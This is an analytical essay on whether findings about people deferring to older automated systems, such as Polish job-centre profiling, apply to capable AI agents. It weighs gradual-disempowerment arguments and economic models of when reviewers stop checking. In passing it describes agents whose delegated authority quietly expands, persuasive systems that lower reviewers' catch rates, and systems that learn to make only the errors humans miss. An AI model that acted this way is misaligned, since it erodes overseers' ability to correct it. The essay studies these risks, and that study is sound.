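# Does Evidence of Delegation Drift from Older Automation Apply to Capable AI Systems?

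## Delegation drift and the question of whether old evidence applies

Delegation drift is the gradual shift of real decision-making from people to an automated system, beyond what anyone explicitly decided. Benefit offices, courts and airlines have used automated systems for decades, and researchers have studied what happened to the people assigned to supervise them. Some writers on AI risk infer from this research that if officials stopped questioning a simple scoring formula, they will probably stop questioning a far more capable AI system too. That inference depends on what shifted authority in the older cases and whether the same causes operate around systems that can learn, argue and act.

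### A clerk and a computed result

Suppose a clerk in a job centre uses a program that assigns each unemployed person a category, which determines what help that person can get. The clerk can change the category, and in her first months she does so fairly often, because talking to people gives her information the program lacks. Then the queue grows, the program turns out to be right most of the time, and a supervisor asks her to explain one of her changes. After two years she no longer changes any categories, although no minister or manager ever took that decision away from her.

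Polish job centres came close to this. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, describes a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles from 24 data points. The government first intended the system to advise staff, who had the final say. Early statistics indicated that clerks overrode the system's result in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

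The figure is striking, but it does not show change over time. Clerks may have used their power at first and then given it up, or they may never have used it. The rules may also explain it. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, reported that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. To that extent, the program got its authority from the people who wrote the rules rather than from a gradual change in clerks' habits.

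Drift therefore requires a change over time that no one explicitly decided on. A ministry that abolishes the clerk's right to change the category has automated the decision deliberately. That may be unwise, but someone chose it and can answer for it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe delegation at its best as a transfer of authority together with responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) presents a borderline case, a proposed policy that continuously reallocates authority between an organization and its AI system as new information arrives. Authority could shift from month to month without a meeting, but this is not drift, because the organization would have adopted the rule for shifting it.

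Machine learning engineers use "drift" differently. They speak of model drift when a predictor loses accuracy because new data no longer resemble the data used to build it. For instance, a formula based on data from a boom year may misjudge who will find work in a recession. Delegation drift instead concerns who controls the decision. It can hide model drift, because clerks who have stopped checking the formula's output won't notice that it has become less accurate.

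### Authority on paper and authority in practice

The clerk lost what Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call real authority, which is effective control over decisions. They distinguish it from formal authority, which is the right to decide. In their theory, a superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but she will not if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, because she might choose something worse herself. A superior with too many matters under her authority also loses real authority, because she has little time to learn about each one and ends up endorsing many proposals that do not serve her well.

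Aghion and Tirole wrote about a superior and a subordinate who are both people. If a scoring program takes the subordinate's place, the clerk becomes the superior who rubber-stamps its scores, which can be a reasonable response to knowing less. The comparison is imperfect because their subordinate puts more effort into finding good projects when he expects to get his way, while a fixed formula makes no effort.

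Psychologists study the matter at the level of the individual. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that is usually right, as when the clerk stops opening the file. Automation bias is following a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A clerk with this bias may open the file, see a note about a chronic illness, and let the category stand because the program produced it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, observes that researchers had typically treated the two separately, and says that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

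Neither is drift, though both can contribute to it. One way to measure supervision is the catch rate, the share of a system's errors that a human reviewer notices and stops. A reviewer who misses a third of the errors in her first week and still misses a third five years later is an unreliable safeguard, but no authority has shifted to the system in that time. Authority can also shift back to people, which is called reversion. They return to their own judgement and use the system less over time, perhaps after it has embarrassed them.

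### Fixed rules, risk scores and AI agents

Most of the older evidence concerns legacy automation, meaning systems that apply fixed rules or a fixed scoring formula and do nothing beyond their programmed output. A fixed rule ties a recorded fact to a consequence, such as stopping a benefit when a household's recorded income passes a set amount. The rule runs without anyone looking at the case, so people exercise judgement mainly in exceptions and appeals, and the rule gains real authority when staff stop making exceptions.

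A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts about a person, that predicts an outcome. An official still decides every case, after seeing the score. The Polish profile was roughly this kind of score, since it grouped people by how close they were to finding a job. GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, reports that each data entry received between 0 and 8 points and that the final calculation determined the profile. One interview question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work, and staff had to match the answer to one of 22 options. The formula could not account for anything the person said that fitted none of them. But the same entries always gave the same profile until someone changed the scoring.

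An AI agent is built on a model that learned its behaviour from training data instead of written rules. Someone gives the agent a goal, and it plans steps and carries them out with software tools. In a job centre, it might read the file, write to employers, book a training course and update the record. Four differences from older automation could change how authority moves.

Staff who work with a fixed formula can learn its typical mistakes once and watch for them. But an agent may retain material from earlier exchanges and adapt to it, so that what a supervisor learned about it earlier no longer applies. Corrections may also improve the agent, in which case checking it less would be sensible.

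Unlike an older scoring tool, an AI agent can answer a clerk who doubts its output, and the answer may be sound or merely persuasive. The agent can also shape her choice before she makes it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for decisions in organizations, warns that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. Reasons might equally help the supervisor, since a bad explanation gives her something to object to, unlike a bare number.

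A capable AI system can take actions as well as recommend them. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, contrasts traditional decision-support systems, which primarily provide recommendations, with agents that initiate actions, coordinate resources and execute tasks. If a busy clerk never gets to a recommendation, nothing happens, but an agent's action has already happened whether or not she reviews it, so overriding it means undoing it.

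Finally, a capable AI system can operate in several organizations at once. The Polish system served job centres in almost 350 towns and cities, but they all belonged to one public service under one parliament. Tomašev and colleagues foresee economies in which agents act for different users, groups and organizations, or for other agents, with objectives that the other parties do not know. There may be nobody in such a chain who can see all of it or withdraw the authority that was delegated.

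With agents, "drift" can also refer to changes in the agent's own behaviour. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in human dealings with agents, distinguishes "accumulated behavioral drift" from "overextension of delegated authority". In the first, the agent moves away from its role or from what the user currently wants. In the second, permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually extend into broader activities. Overextension is delegation drift, but it happens differently than in the clerk's story. The clerk stopped using a power she had, whereas a user whose agent still has last month's access to the company accounts may never have noticed that there was access to withdraw.

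### The gradual-disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues in six steps that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

1. Economies, cultures and states at present produce outcomes that broadly suit people, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems in line through explicit acts such as voting and consumer choice, and also implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
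3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may move further from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble spreads. Companies can turn economic power into influence over regulation, for example, and regulation into more economic power.
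6. If several systems go wrong together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to sustain themselves.

The third step is conditional, so the argument needs a reason to expect that institutions will come to rely less on people. Kulveit and colleagues point to local incentives. A firm that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to one that cedes control to AI. States face similar pressure from rivals, and administrators see a way to make services cheaper and faster. Each party acts sensibly given its own position, so the overall result can come about without anyone wanting it.

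A clerk who accepts every computed category because the queue is long, or because a change might bring trouble from her supervisor, is following a local incentive. If many institutions show this kind of delegation drift, the claim that they hand over decisions piece by piece becomes more credible. The pattern also matches a detail of the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues, in which politicians ostensibly make the decisions but look to AI systems for advice on what legislation to pass, how to write it and what the law even is. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the politicians keep formal authority but lose real authority.

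The match with *Gradual Disempowerment* is looser than it first appears, however, because the pressures it describes are largely competitive. Competition can lead a board to hand purchasing over to an AI system by open vote as easily as by neglect, so the paper's argument would hold even if clerks were found to guard their discretion well. Drift makes the prospect worse because a handover can then go further than anyone voted for, and with less notice.

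Drift has no bearing on whether institutions then stop needing people. A job centre whose clerk approves every category still needs her to conduct the interviews, and the government still relies largely on taxes from people who work. For Kulveit and colleagues, the deeper danger begins when that dependence ends. They support this mainly by comparison with "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens, and with the claim that AI, unlike earlier technology, could replace human thought almost everywhere. Counting overrides cannot settle whether institutions will stop depending on people. Kulveit and colleagues list historical analysis of past technological transitions among the work still to do.

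### What it takes for a finding to carry over

Social scientists call the general problem external validity. *External Validity* (2015) quotes Campbell and Stanley's classic definition, which concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which an effect can be extended. EGAP's guide for researchers who run experiments, *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, uses nearly the same list. All four items differ between the Polish job centres and a company that uses AI agents. The people are engineers or managers rather than clerks, the setting is a business rather than a public office, and the system takes actions rather than showing a category on a screen. The measure also differs, because an agent that works unattended may leave no overrides to count, and a researcher would have to look at permissions or at work that nobody reviewed.

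The finding can still apply to agents despite such differences if what caused clerks to accept the computed profile is also present where agents are used. The override rate alone doesn't show what that cause was. If clerks accepted the profile because they had no time to examine it, the finding should extend to any workplace where output arrives faster than people can check it, and agents that work quickly and in large numbers would make such workplaces common. If clerks accepted it mainly because they feared their supervisors, the finding extends to agents only where managers treat the agent's output as the norm and expect people to explain departures from it.

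A cause can also have effects in the same direction but of different sizes in two settings. Heavier workloads might reduce checking of a risk score by a tenth and checking of an agent by half. Claiming that the direction of an effect carries over therefore requires weaker assumptions than claiming that its size does.

For this reason, whether old evidence applies is three separate questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether authority moves towards the system, or whether people keep the authority they have or go back to their own judgement. To answer this question about direction, only the sign of the effect has to carry over from older automation, not its size. But the evidence must follow the same people or offices over time, which a single override rate does not do.

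Estimating how fast authority moves requires the size of the effect as well as its direction, and the setting matters a great deal. Poland introduced its profiles through a reform of the whole employment service, whereas Kulveit and colleagues point out that developers can copy AI systems for the price of computing power and update them far more quickly than people acquire skills. They add that regulators may fail to keep pace, so a shift in authority that would do little harm over thirty years might do a good deal over three.

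Delegation is reversible if people can take back the authority they handed over, whether or not each act done under it can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues rightly treat deleting a database as less reversible than drafting an email. But an owner whose agent deletes a database may switch the agent off the same evening, while a firm whose agent only drafts emails may find after some years that nobody else there knows the customers.

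The Polish case is encouraging on this point. The Human Rights Commissioner referred the profiling system to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that it breached the constitution, and the government moved to abolish it by December 2019. The state was still able to remove the program even though clerks had seldom overruled it. But the job centres still had their staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills wherever they anticipate automation. An institution that has done so for long enough could have no one left who can make its decisions, even if it kept every legal right to take them back.

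## Three positions on whether the old evidence carries over

People who agree about what happened to clerks who worked with computed categories can still disagree about what it implies for capable AI. Under the lower-bound position, authority will move to AI systems at least as far and as fast as it moved to simpler ones. Under the novelty position, the older findings are irrelevant because AI will change institutions in ways no earlier system could. Under the continuity position, the findings do apply, but so does the history of protests, lawsuits and regulations that held earlier technologies back. Each position rests on at least one factual premise that could be false.

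### The lower-bound position

On this view, capable AI keeps the pressures that led people to defer to older systems and adds more.

1. People check an automated system less when it is usually right and they have little time.
2. Both conditions will hold where people supervise capable AI.
3. Capability, speed and persuasion push in the same direction, and nothing else about AI pushes back as hard.
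4. Therefore authority will move to capable AI at least as far and as fast as it moved to older systems.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues along these lines about software security, where AI models now write programs, defend them and probe them for flaws. He describes a person who at first approves each action, later monitors a stream of actions, and finally gets a summary after the work is done. One cause is the complacency that psychologists found in people using older automation, which he says affects experts as well as novices and is hard to train away. The other is that waiting for approval delays a repair that a program could make in seconds, so Ghanem expects organizations to remove the approval step.

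He can cite decades of research on how people work with machines to support his claim about complacency, but he argues for the effect of speed from incentives alone. His paper describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which programs found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 percent of those they found. But the organizers banned human involvement from the start, so the contest shows that such programs can work without human approval, not that supervisors gradually stop requiring it.

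However, openly deciding to remove an approval step is not drift. Speed produces drift only if the step is still officially required but staff approve whatever they receive, or if one team after another skips it without a company-wide decision.

A formula in Ghanem's paper gives the lower-bound position some further support. Let b(x) be the probability that a system makes an error on task x, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses that error. Averaged over all tasks, the probability that an error gets through is

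E[b(x)] × E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x)).

The first part is the system's average error rate times the reviewer's average miss rate. The second part, the covariance, is positive if the reviewer tends to miss errors on the same tasks that the system gets wrong. Suppose a system errs on 10 percent of tasks and a reviewer misses 20 percent of errors planted at random. If her misses are unrelated to where the system errs, 2 tasks in 100 end with an unnoticed error. If she misses half of the system's own errors, 5 in 100 do. A catch rate measured with planted errors would then overstate how well she catches the system's own errors.

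Ghanem developed this mainly for AI models that check other AI models, which may miss the same errors because they learned from similar data. He expects people to be more independent of the machine, though less so if they read its answer before forming their own. In a controlled study he cites, people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure programs and were more likely to believe that their programs were secure. This result fits the lower-bound position, but the study compared people with and without an assistant and didn't track how anyone's checking changed over time.

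Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, apply similar reasoning to an AI company's own staff. They reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. One passage describes how a company could come to rely on AI too much. Teams begin by giving a model low-risk work such as unit tests and documentation. As the model continues to do good work, they give it more autonomy and check it less closely, until it takes over tasks from senior engineers and writes most of the new software. By then the staff no longer understand the software well enough to notice that something has gone wrong.

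This can happen even if the model has no bad intentions. Barrett and colleagues say that the ability to act autonomously is the only capability strictly required, and that developers will build it into future models because customers want it. Their argument is easier to accept than one about AI systems that deceive their makers, because it requires only that managers reward good work with trust.

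They are more confident than their evidence supports, however. They call organizational drift "well-documented even in safety-conscious industries" with decades of experience, and infer that AI teams will drift too. They name no study or accident in that passage, so a reader can't check whether the causes in those industries match those expected in an AI company. They also limit their claim to companies without robust oversight, and say that drift "requires active countermeasures to resist". So they predict what will happen if managers do nothing, but not how well countermeasures would work.

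The third premise of the lower-bound position could fail because AI might remove some old pressures while adding new ones. Ghanem himself reports that experts who had stopped paying attention to reliable automation became vigilant again when its reliability varied. An AI system that solves a hard problem and then fails at an easy one might therefore keep its supervisors more alert than a dependable formula would. If so, the second premise is also doubtful. Researchers can measure whether people respond to AI's errors this way, but they need to test it with AI, because the older studies can't show how erratic the new systems will seem.

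### The novelty position

Every study of clerks and risk scores took place in a world that still needed clerks. The novelty position starts from this fact.

1. Earlier technologies replaced people in particular tasks and left institutions dependent on them for the rest.
2. This dependence limited how much authority people could lose and how badly institutions could treat them.
3. Capable AI can replace people in nearly all mental work, which would end the dependence.
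4. Therefore evidence gathered while institutions depended on people cannot show what happens afterwards.

*Gradual Disempowerment* supplies the premises for this position but does not draw its conclusion, since Kulveit and colleagues use historical precedents themselves. On the economy, they write that past technologies either made people more efficient or automated narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic. A calculator does the sum, but someone still has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. AI systems can increasingly choose the calculation and interpret the result too. Following the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, they conclude that AI could replace workers outright instead of moving them into more complex jobs.

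Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about the state. Governments depend on taxpayers, on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and on officials, who have some discretion in interpreting the law. AI could make a government less dependent on all of these people while increasing its power to watch and control them. They argue that every abusive government in the past still needed people and would eventually collapse if it failed to meet their basic needs. They see a similar limit in culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to disappear with them, but it might survive if AI systems could spread it without human followers.

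An example in *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that old evidence could be misleading, not just irrelevant. In a simplified model of an economy that gradually automates every task, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. An economist with data only from the early years would conclude that automation is good for wages and fail to predict the collapse. The model shows that such a reversal is possible, although it can't show that one is likely. If delegation worked the same way, decades of harmless reliance on computers would be weak evidence that relying on capable AI systems is also harmless.

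The third premise is the most clearly empirical. Kulveit and colleagues mostly write that AI "may" or "has the potential to" replace people across mental work, and it would have to do so cheaply enough for institutions to stop needing them. The second premise is harder to test. People may have kept their influence because institutions depended on them, or because of laws, habits and moral convictions that would outlast the dependence. Kulveit and colleagues write of this dependence that "we have never seen its absence".

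If no institution has ever managed without people, no precedent can show how such an institution would behave. Yet Kulveit and colleagues rely on precedents throughout. Besides oil-rich states, they cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign as an example of how companies turn money into influence over policy and culture. Both examples become less informative about AI the more it differs from the past.

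The problem is just as serious for a writer who cites the complacency research. Someone who thinks AI is too new for the fairly happy outcome of the Industrial Revolution to be reassuring cannot consistently treat studies of inattentive operators as a warning. They have to set aside both and argue from theory alone.

Giving up the pure position and using precedent only as evidence of the direction of an effect avoids this problem. Oil-rich states differ in how much they depend on taxpayers. If governments listen less to citizens where that dependence is weaker, the pattern supports the general claim, but extending it to a state that needs no taxpayers at all requires a further assumption. This is a reasonable way to read Kulveit and colleagues.

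The novelty position also concerns something different from most of the old evidence. Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI is uniquely disruptive to economies, cultures and states. Delegation drift begins with reviewers who are short of time, such as a clerk with forty files on her desk, and that shortage doesn't depend on where the government gets its revenue. Findings about overloaded reviewers could hold for as long as people still review anything. The novelty position is therefore more persuasive about whether people could ever regain authority than about the first years in which they lose it.

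### The continuity position

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known statement of the continuity position, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They reject the tendency to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

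*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument about timing on the theory of how innovations spread. In slides on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products that companies build with it, such as a code editor, and stresses that the gap between models and products is big. Early adoption and the slower work of adapting to the product come after that. According to a course page at Aalborg University, the essay predicts that effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions will be enough to keep people in control.

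Applied to delegation drift, the position looks like this:

1. AI spreads through the same firms, markets and laws as earlier general-purpose technologies, at a pace that those institutions largely determine.
2. When earlier technologies harmed people or took decisions from them, people resisted, and their resistance sometimes slowed or redirected the technology.
3. Resistance will still work against AI, and will come soon enough.
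4. Therefore the old evidence of drift applies to AI, together with the old evidence of how people stopped or reversed it.

All three premises are empirical. The first, about speed, could fail if organizations adopt AI much faster than they adopted electricity, or if the technology itself changes too much. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with advanced AI but exclude "superintelligent" AI, which they consider incoherent as people usually conceive of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, starts from the opposite assumption and argues that they underestimate the changes superintelligent AI may bring. The two sides disagree about which AI systems will exist, not about what happened to clerks, so no study of older automation can settle the dispute.

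In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi defend a different version of continuity. They regard AI as a new stage in a long industrial revolution that also produced modern markets and bureaucracies. AI, markets and bureaucracies all simplify the world so that people can act on a large scale. A price or a census category leaves out most of what is true about the thing it describes, and the omissions tend to help some people and hurt others. Farrell and Shalizi concede that AI is not just another old technology and say they aren't trying to predict the future, but they expect struggles over these simplifications to continue and perhaps intensify.

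Their example from nineteenth-century Chicago shows how slow such a struggle can be. Merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators learned to mix better grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, profiting at the farmers' expense. The farmers felt cheated but had trouble organizing against a system that seemed technical and whose unfairness was hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble describing what AI does to them. If they are right, people may notice that they are worse off long before they can say what they want changed. This is a weakness in the continuity position's third premise, although Farrell and Shalizi support that position.

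The same essay describes a less visible obstacle to drift. Senior officials in China have judged provincial administrators by statistics such as economic growth, and the administrators have responded by manipulating the figures. If the senior officials turn to AI-written reports instead, Farrell and Shalizi expect subordinates to shape the documents the AI works from. A minister who accepts every such report would appear to have handed real authority to the AI, but some of that authority might belong to the people who write its source material. This would limit how much authority the AI gains without returning any to the minister.

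### Jedlička's objection about missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most direct challenge to gradual-disempowerment forecasts on historical grounds. His main objection is that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contain only positive feedback, so societies in them slide towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. Positive feedback strengthens the process that caused it, as when a company uses its profits from AI to lobby for weaker rules on AI. Jedlička argues that the scenarios leave out negative feedback, which dampens the process, as when layoffs lead to strikes that slow further automation.

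His historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which labourers destroyed threshing machines. A current example is the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on the use of AI. He thinks the people AI displaces may be better able to organize than earlier workers were, because AI threatens skilled professionals. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries, since European labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over deployment could lead them in different directions, which makes a single global process less likely.

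Jedlička adds a psychological mechanism that works in individuals, called reactance, which is the urge to restore a freedom that someone feels is under threat. A clerk who thinks that a program is taking away her judgement might begin to override it more often. That would be reversion, and researchers could test this prediction in an office.

The charge that these scenarios contain only positive feedback is too strong, at least against Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss protest, police discretion, and the checks that the state, the economy and culture place on one another, but they claim that AI will weaken these restraints. Jedlička acknowledges part of this when he notes that they expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will use these restraints while they still work.

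His examples also fit delegation drift less well than they fit job losses. The Luddites could see the looms and knew who owned them. A shift in real authority may leave every official in place with the same title and salary, so people may have no grievance to organize around. Formal institutions can still act in such cases, as Poland's constitutional court did when it ruled against the profiling of the unemployed, but a court can respond only after someone notices a problem and brings a case.

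Jedlička calls his historical analogies "mainly heuristic" and accepts that the uprisings he cites often had only a short-lived effect. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that people survived. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but this does not guarantee that they would escape one set by systems more intelligent than people.

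### How the positions answer one another

A defender of the lower-bound position can argue against the continuity position that people can resist drift only if they notice it, and drift reduces the number who do. In the scenario Barrett and colleagues describe, engineers lose the ability to recognize failures as they stop checking for them. Strikes and lawsuits come from people outside the office, who know even less about what goes on in it.

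The continuity side can respond that the lower-bound argument includes only the pressures towards drift and omits the well-studied arrangements that reduce complacency. Ghanem describes designs that require a person to form a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, and he reports evidence that they reduce over-reliance. He also answers his own worry about speed by suggesting that an accountable person could decide in advance which actions a program may take at once, limited to those the organization can reverse in a tolerable time. The program would then ask for approval only in the remaining cases, which might be few enough for someone to examine properly. But organizations would have to adopt such rules deliberately, and both Ghanem and Barrett and colleagues expect pressure to avoid that kind of friction.

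A stronger reply from the novelty position is that many of the old brakes worked because institutions needed people's labor or cooperation, and AI might remove that need. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a government fears mass protest partly because the police might refuse to suppress it. Even a successful remedy can weaken another brake. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs, those people become financially dependent on the state and lose the influence they had as taxpayers.

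Jedlička implicitly answers this. He argues that people respond to what they expect, and may act long before the technology reaches the stage they fear. Workers who strike now still have labor to withhold. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such anticipation becomes strong enough to redirect AI development. If he is right, forecasts of disempowerment could help prevent it.

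But anticipating AI could also lead an institution to lose the people it would need to reverse course before any AI system had replaced them. The evidence here is a single anecdote in *AI as Social Technology*. One of its authors asked a person close to DOGE, the Trump administration's programme of cuts to the federal government, whether dismissing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then eliminate most of the positions anyway.

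Farrell and Shalizi also dispute the novelty position's claim that institutions could stop needing people. Much of a bureaucracy's work is choosing between goals that cannot be measured on a common scale, such as immediate help for the unemployed and a longer-term stimulus to the economy. No calculation can show which choice is best, so they conclude that AI cannot replace bureaucracy entirely. But this shows only that someone or something must make a political choice, and a government could still leave that choice to an AI system that makes it badly.

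The dispute between the lower-bound and novelty positions is largely about the stages by which institutions would stop depending on people. They would first have to go through a long period of partial dependence, during which clerks would still be short of time and supervisors would still trust a system with a good record. Supporters of the novelty position can accept all this and reply that a lower bound on how fast people stop checking doesn't show whether they could start again.

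The positions therefore lead to different expectations about direction, speed and reversibility:

| | Direction | Speed | Reversibility | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Towards the system | At least as fast as with older automation | Harder as people lose understanding | People keep checking AI as closely as older systems, or more so, over months of use |
| Novelty | Old evidence cannot settle it | Old evidence cannot settle it | Possibly none once institutions stop needing people | Causes measured around older systems accurately predict behaviour around AI |
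| Continuity | Towards the system, with setbacks and reversals | As fast as institutions allow | Possible through law, politics and protest | Authority keeps moving after people notice harm and try to stop it |

Some findings, such as a long period in which nobody resisted AI, would do little to show which position is right. The novelty position predicts such a period, and it would not rule out the continuity position, because Jedlička allows that drift could continue for years before unrest broke out without warning. Cases in which people tried to take authority back are more informative, because they show what the attempt required and whether the institution still had anyone who could do the work.

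## A model of when people stop checking a system

Whether people will defer to capable AI as they did to older systems depends on why they stopped checking those systems. Economists treat checking as a choice, in which a person examines a case if she expects the benefit to outweigh the effort. A model based on that idea can't show how much checking will happen in a given office, but it does show which properties of a system encourage or discourage checking.

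### Why the better-informed party decides

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate possible projects. The superior has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, the subordinate has probability e, and each must work harder to raise that probability. If the superior knows, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The more closely their aims agree, the higher α is, and it equals 1 when they agree fully. She accepts his proposal, so he has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not.

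She therefore gains (1 − αe)B from being informed. Suppose B is 100. If the subordinate is informed 40 percent of the time and α is 0.5, the gain is 80. If he is informed 90 percent of the time and α is 0.9, the gain is 19. So she supervises more when she has more at stake, and less when her subordinate is capable and shares her aims. She also investigates less when a decision is urgent.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model by giving the superior an AI that investigates for her alongside a human subordinate. The AI identifies her best project with probability E, at no extra cost. If the AI has the final decision, the subordinate's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing, so he makes less effort as the AI improves. If he has the final decision, his effort also falls because he can rely on the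 AI when he finds nothing himself, but it falls by less.

In a simple version of their model with α at 0.9, the superior expects 0.9B without any AI, because the person then makes full effort. With an AI that has the final decision and finds the best project half the time, she expects only 0.725B. The AI must succeed about 89 percent of the time to match what she expects without it. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization may prefer a less reliable AI, or even a biased one, to keep people working. But if effort responds only weakly to the AI's reliability, or if the person's aims are far from the employer's, a better AI is always worth having.

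Their human subordinate looks for projects, whereas an official who oversees an AI system looks for its errors. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models something closer to the official's job. A recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a candidate and investigates further only if enough doubt remains to justify the effort. A more precise AI leaves fewer doubtful cases, so the recruiter investigates less, and the two together can become less accurate. In a field experiment, he also found that recruiters who had the better of two imperfect AI systems were less accurate than those who had the worse one. The model exaggerates the effect by assuming that effort always produces the right answer, although Dell'Acqua expects accuracy to dip even without that assumption.

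### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with hypothetical numbers. An official reviews payments that a system proposes. Let p be the probability that a proposal is wrong, q the probability that she catches an error if she checks, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of a check. Checking pays if

p × q × L > c.

Suppose L is 10,000, q is 0.6 and c is 100. If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time, a check prevents an expected loss of 300 and costs 100, so it is worthwhile. At an error rate of 1 percent, a check prevents an expected loss of only 60, and a sensible official stops checking. A check breaks even at an error rate of about 1.67 percent.

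Near that point, a more accurate system can lead to more uncaught errors. At an error rate of 1.7 percent, the official still checks, and 0.68 percent of payments end in an uncaught error. At 1.6 percent, she stops checking, and the full 1.6 percent go uncaught. The organization's expected cost per payment still falls slightly, from 168, including the check, to 160. But more than twice as many people receive wrong payments, and they gain nothing from the time the official saves.

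This helps explain why some models predict that better AI improves joint performance and others don't. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find that it does, provided workers judge the AI's ability correctly. Workers in their model spend the effort they save on additional projects, and the model counts this as a gain, while Dell'Acqua's result concerns only accuracy.

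Suppose that the system is still wrong 5 percent of the time but argues so persuasively that the official catches only a tenth of its errors. A check prevents an expected loss of 50, so she stops checking, as she did when the error rate was 1 percent. But the expected loss per unchecked decision is now 500, compared with 100 at the lower error rate. An auditor who counted only overrides would see none in either case.

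### Changing one property at a time

The table changes the starting example in five ways.

| System or workplace | p | q | L | c | Loss a check prevents | Checking pays? | Expected loss if unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 0.6 | 10,000 | 100 | 300 | Yes | 500 |
| More accurate | 1% | 0.6 | 10,000 | 100 | 60 | No | 100 |
| More persuasive | 5% | 0.1 | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | No | 500 |
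| Learns from corrections | 2% | 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | No | 200 |
| Acts on its own | 5% | 0.6 | 50,000 | 100 | 1,500 | Yes | 2,500 |
| More cases per official | 5% | 0.6 | 10,000 | 400 | 300 | No | 500 |

In the row on learning, the system starts with 5 errors in 100 payments, of which officials catch 3. It learns from their corrections until it makes only the 2 errors they would miss. Officials are then right to stop checking, because checks no longer catch anything and the expected cost has fallen from 300 to 200. The danger is that the system could start making new errors after officials have stopped checking. Catch rates may also fall because errors become rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on AI output in fields where errors are expensive, points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets.

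Explanations from an AI system could also raise q. If they helped the official catch 90 percent of errors, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 1.1 percent. But the kind of explanation matters. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who read a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns regulated firms, advises buyers to ask whether a system can detect when it is wrong and whether they can trace its citations, as well as how accurate it is.

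People have more reason to check a system that acts on its own, as long as they can check before it acts. With L at 50,000, a check prevents an expected loss of 300 even if the system is wrong only 1 percent of the time, so an official who had stopped checking should start again. But if she sees the action only afterwards and can recover just 2,500 of the loss, a check at an error rate of 5 percent saves an expected 75, less than the check costs. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, in which a subordinate may start a project without approval and the superior can stop it later at a cost. The superior intervenes only when the expected damage is large. An organization that drops prior approval therefore weakens the incentive to check just as errors become more expensive.

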